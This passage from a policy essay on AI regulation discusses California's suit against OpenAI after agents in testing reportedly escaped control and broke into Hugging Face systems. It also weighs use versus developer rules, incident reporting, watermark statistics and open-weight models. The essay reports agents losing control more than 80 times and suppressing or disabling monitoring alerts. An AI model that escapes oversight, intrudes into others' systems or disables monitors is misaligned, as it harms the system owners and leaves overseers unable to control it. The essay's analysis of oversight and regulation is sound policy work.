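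The damage was limited, so the assumption that courts can act afterwards held in this case. It might not have held if the agents had expected to find their answers in a hospital's or power company's systems.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI claims it learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these allegations.

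Bonta relies on two laws that were not written for AI. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state stop a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires him to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, so he avoids the difficulty a criminal prosecutor would face.

The suit also depends on what OpenAI had disclosed, because Bonta argues that the company's assurances about secure testing and constant monitoring misled the public. A company that had published nothing about its safety practices would have been harder to accuse of deception, so voluntary statements can help enforce a conduct rule. But the risk of such a suit can also give a company's lawyers a reason to advise publishing less, which is an argument for making safety reports compulsory.

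OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. But if every lab has the problem, that supports a rule covering all of them more than it supports OpenAI's defence.

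The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both of the named OpenAI entities, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would hardly affect OpenAI's plans. A court could arrive at a far larger sum by counting every customer whom a statement misled, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. But the most important remedy is probably the order he seeks, which would make the company change how it tests its models.

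### Regulating uses or regulating developers

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether the law should focus on what people do with AI or on the companies that build it. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, is the best-known advocate of regulating uses. Writing for the firm, Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have always treated technology this way. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not restrict hammer-making. Legislators also left the basic protocols of the internet unregulated, while people who used websites to break the law were still liable.

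Perault also argues that development rules fail to protect consumers because they do not change whether a fraudster is liable for fraud. The rules do impose costs, which large companies can absorb but startups often cannot. He would spend money on training prosecutors instead. a16z has compared regulating development to a bank shot in billiards, since it tries to stop fraud indirectly, by making every toolmaker assess how others might misuse its product. In a16z's January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, members of the firm added that development rules are hard to define, easy to get around and soon out of date.

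These are good arguments about voice fraud and most deepfakes, where a person chooses to do harm and existing law often covers it. They are weaker where offenders are anonymous, as in the trade in nudification tools. They are weakest for the Hugging Face break-in, because the AI system itself broke in, which a tool like a hammer cannot do. Even so, Steven Sinofsky, the former Microsoft executive who objected to Claude's watermark, argued in the a16z interview *Steven Sinofsky* (2026) that existing laws may already address many of AI's risks. The interview was published six days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in.

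Sinofsky's side could answer that OpenAI was the user, since it ran the test, and that Bonta has found existing laws to sue it under. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes much of the dispute, because the use that went wrong was the development of a model. A court that orders OpenAI to run safer tests would be regulating development, but only after an accident and only for one company.

The case for regulating developers goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and that a model is hard to control once many people have it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers add, and how they test them, before anyone uses it.

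Dean Ball has worked on both deepfakes and the most advanced AI systems. He would punish people who maliciously distribute deepfakes, but not the toolmakers. For the most advanced systems, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer rules for the large companies that build them. They note that identity fraud and child sexual abuse material are already illegal. Their concern is new risks, such as systems that deceive their developers or make large cyberattacks possible, which may first emerge while a company is still training a model.

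Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise use rules for burdening every business that adopts AI, and they also criticise rules triggered by a model's properties. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to identify the most powerful ones. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding because it used more computation to answer each question. It would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold.

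Even measuring training computation is difficult. Legislators would have to decide whether to count a training run that failed and restarted, or the computation a company used to generate training data. Developers would have a reason to favor whichever answer kept them under the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power, which they think would cover five to ten American firms. The rules could then cover the company's conduct, including how it protects its secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders. This would address Perault's worry about startups, and it suits the Hugging Face case, in which one of the models was unreleased and the failure lay in how OpenAI ran its tests. But a small company with a cheaper method could build something dangerous without meeting the spending threshold.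 Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

### The nudification ban as a model

The EU's ban on nudification systems already combines the two approaches. It forbids a harmful use, but its second test depends on how the provider designed the system, specifically whether the forbidden images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whether the safeguards are adequate. Bonta asks nearly the same questions about OpenAI's agents. A legislature could try to extend the test to other dangerous capabilities, for example by prohibiting systems that foreseeably carry out cyberattacks and lack adequate safeguards.

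Such a rule would have the advantage of covering small but capable models like o1-mini, because it would not depend on a computing threshold. It would also require more of providers as safeguards improved, and it would not affect the great majority of developers, whose systems lack the relevant capabilities.

The test is harder to apply outside the field it came from. Nobody has a legitimate need to make a realistic nude of a person who has refused consent. But the skill an agent needs to break into a network can also help a company find its own weaknesses before criminals do, which is one reason to measure that skill. The network owner's permission separates legitimate from harmful use, much as consent does for images, but a model often cannot check whether the person instructing it has that permission. Biology lacks even this distinction, because the same knowledge can help someone develop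 a vaccine or poison people.

Harmful behaviour can also be hard to reproduce in a test. An inspector can type a few hundred prompts into an image generator and count the nudes, but the Hugging Face attack grew out of many agents working over several days. Bonta also points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An inspector who sees no bad behaviour in a short test can therefore conclude little.

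The largest difference is in how many failures society can tolerate. The EU accepts safeguards that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of forbidden images. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts. If people make 1,000 attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

For an image generator, a single safeguard failure means one victim, which is a serious wrong but far better than a thousand. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, one failure might be enough to cause one. Keeping the probability of any failure below 1% over the same 1,000 attempts would take a safeguard that fails no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from each failed attempt would have a better chance of succeeding.

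The EU test would also apply too late, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The July break-in happened during a company's own testing, so a version of Article 5 for dangerous capabilities would have to cover developers' work before release.

### Agents that identify themselves

Disclosure still matters for AI systems that act, but it becomes several duties. The simplest is the notice under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, in which an agent discloses that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The notice helps a tenant who is negotiating rent by message and does not know that the replies come from an AI agent working for the landlord. It may not make the agent less persuasive, since labels hardly changed how much AI-written arguments persuaded readers in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

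Legal scholars have also proposed registering agents and giving each an identifier that can be traced to a responsible company. A bank's website could then block unidentified agents, and a victim could find out which company to contact. After the July attack, Hugging Face announced the intrusion several days before OpenAI publicly connected it to its own testing. An identifier might have shortened that delay, but agents that get in with stolen credentials, as these did, are unlikely to identify themselves. The scheme would work mainly by making traffic without identifiers look suspicious, which would require nearly every legitimate agent to be registered.

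Watermarks may be more useful against deception at scale than against a single fake. Susser and colleagues compare this use to testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without diagnosing anyone. A platform could estimate how much of its content is AI-generated even if its detector makes many mistakes about individual posts:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

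Suppose the detector catches 80% of AI posts, wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and flags 8% of the posts in a discussion. The estimated AI share is (0.08 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 9%. If the estimate jumped to 40% in the week before a referendum, the platform would have good reason to investigate, but it could not fairly accuse any single author. The estimate is a minimum because it misses text from models that add no mark, and an operation that wanted to avoid notice would use one of those models.

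### Reports by the developers

Developers can also disclose information about themselves. These disclosures are mainly for officials and independent experts, who can do more with a warning than someone scrolling past a label. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares laws in California, New York and Illinois that combine transparency, published safety plans and incident reports.

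California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but it explains how companies can meet binding duties under the AI Act. The table compares all three with the legislation that Amodei proposed in November.

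| Rule | What developers report about risks | When they report incidents | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A public safety framework, with summaries of internal risks for the state | Within 15 days, to the state | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | A public safety framework | Within 72 hours, to the state | No |
| EU, AI Act and code for general-purpose models | A safety framework and model reports, for the Commission's AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
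| Amodei's proposal | An assessment whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins | For serious incidents, with sensitive details only for regulators or evaluators | Yes, including training and internal use |

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53. KQED found that the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports under the law go to the state's emergency services office, not the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that the law is strong but the work is not finished.

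Voluntary disclosure filled the gap only partly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control while admitting to more than 80, which would mean the public knew of about a third at most. In August, 15 states demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The gap probably extends beyond OpenAI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst, including how training produced the behaviour.

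Incident reports depend on the developer noticing the incident and reporting it honestly, much as content marks depend on the provider's cooperation. Amodei's proposals would partly replace trust with inspection. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test frontier models, and evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. He also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors, and legislation to moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

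Amodei runs one of the companies these rules would cover, and Perault warns that costly duties can protect established firms from new ones. But Amodei has applied part of the plan to Anthropic without waiting for rivals. The company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it has moved the training of its next model from November to January. Amodei argues that voluntary steps cannot be enough because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause near certain danger points. This supports his argument, especially because Anthropic is one of the four.

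The power to block a model is also risky, because officials could use it arbitrarily. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the Trump administration as already regularly blocking frontier model releases without specifying its criteria. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process, which would require officials to give reasons. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto anything they pass.

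### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight models weaken both labels and bans, because anyone who downloads one can remove its marking software and its safeguards. The EU holds that person responsible for the changed system, which is sensible, but enforcement depends on finding them. For nudification, the result is a continuing trade with many victims. With a model that could direct attacks on computer networks, one capable group with a private copy might do serious harm, and nobody outside the group would receive a report on what its AI agents had done.

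An official can order a company to withdraw a model from its own service within hours, but no order can retrieve copies from thousands of private computers. A duty on the developer is therefore useful only before it publishes the model's parameters. At that point, the developer could still test what the model does after someone removes its protections, which testing it only as released would not show.

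This would have drawbacks. In a16z's January podcast, the firm's speakers argued that regulatory uncertainty is already discouraging open releases and favouring companies with more resources. Independent researchers use open models to study AI without a company's permission, and small firms use them to avoid depending on a large supplier. A duty based on company size, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would spare most of these researchers and firms, provided legislators did not pass the developer's liability on to everyone who modifies a model for an ordinary purpose.

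A domestic law would not bind a developer in another country. Amodei's answer to Chinese competition is to restrict chip exports, block remote access to data centres and protect American companies' models from theft and copying. Those measures may slow a foreign company's progress, but they cannot stop it from giving away a capable model once it has built one. Americans and Europeans could then download the model regardless of what their own legislatures required of domestic companies.
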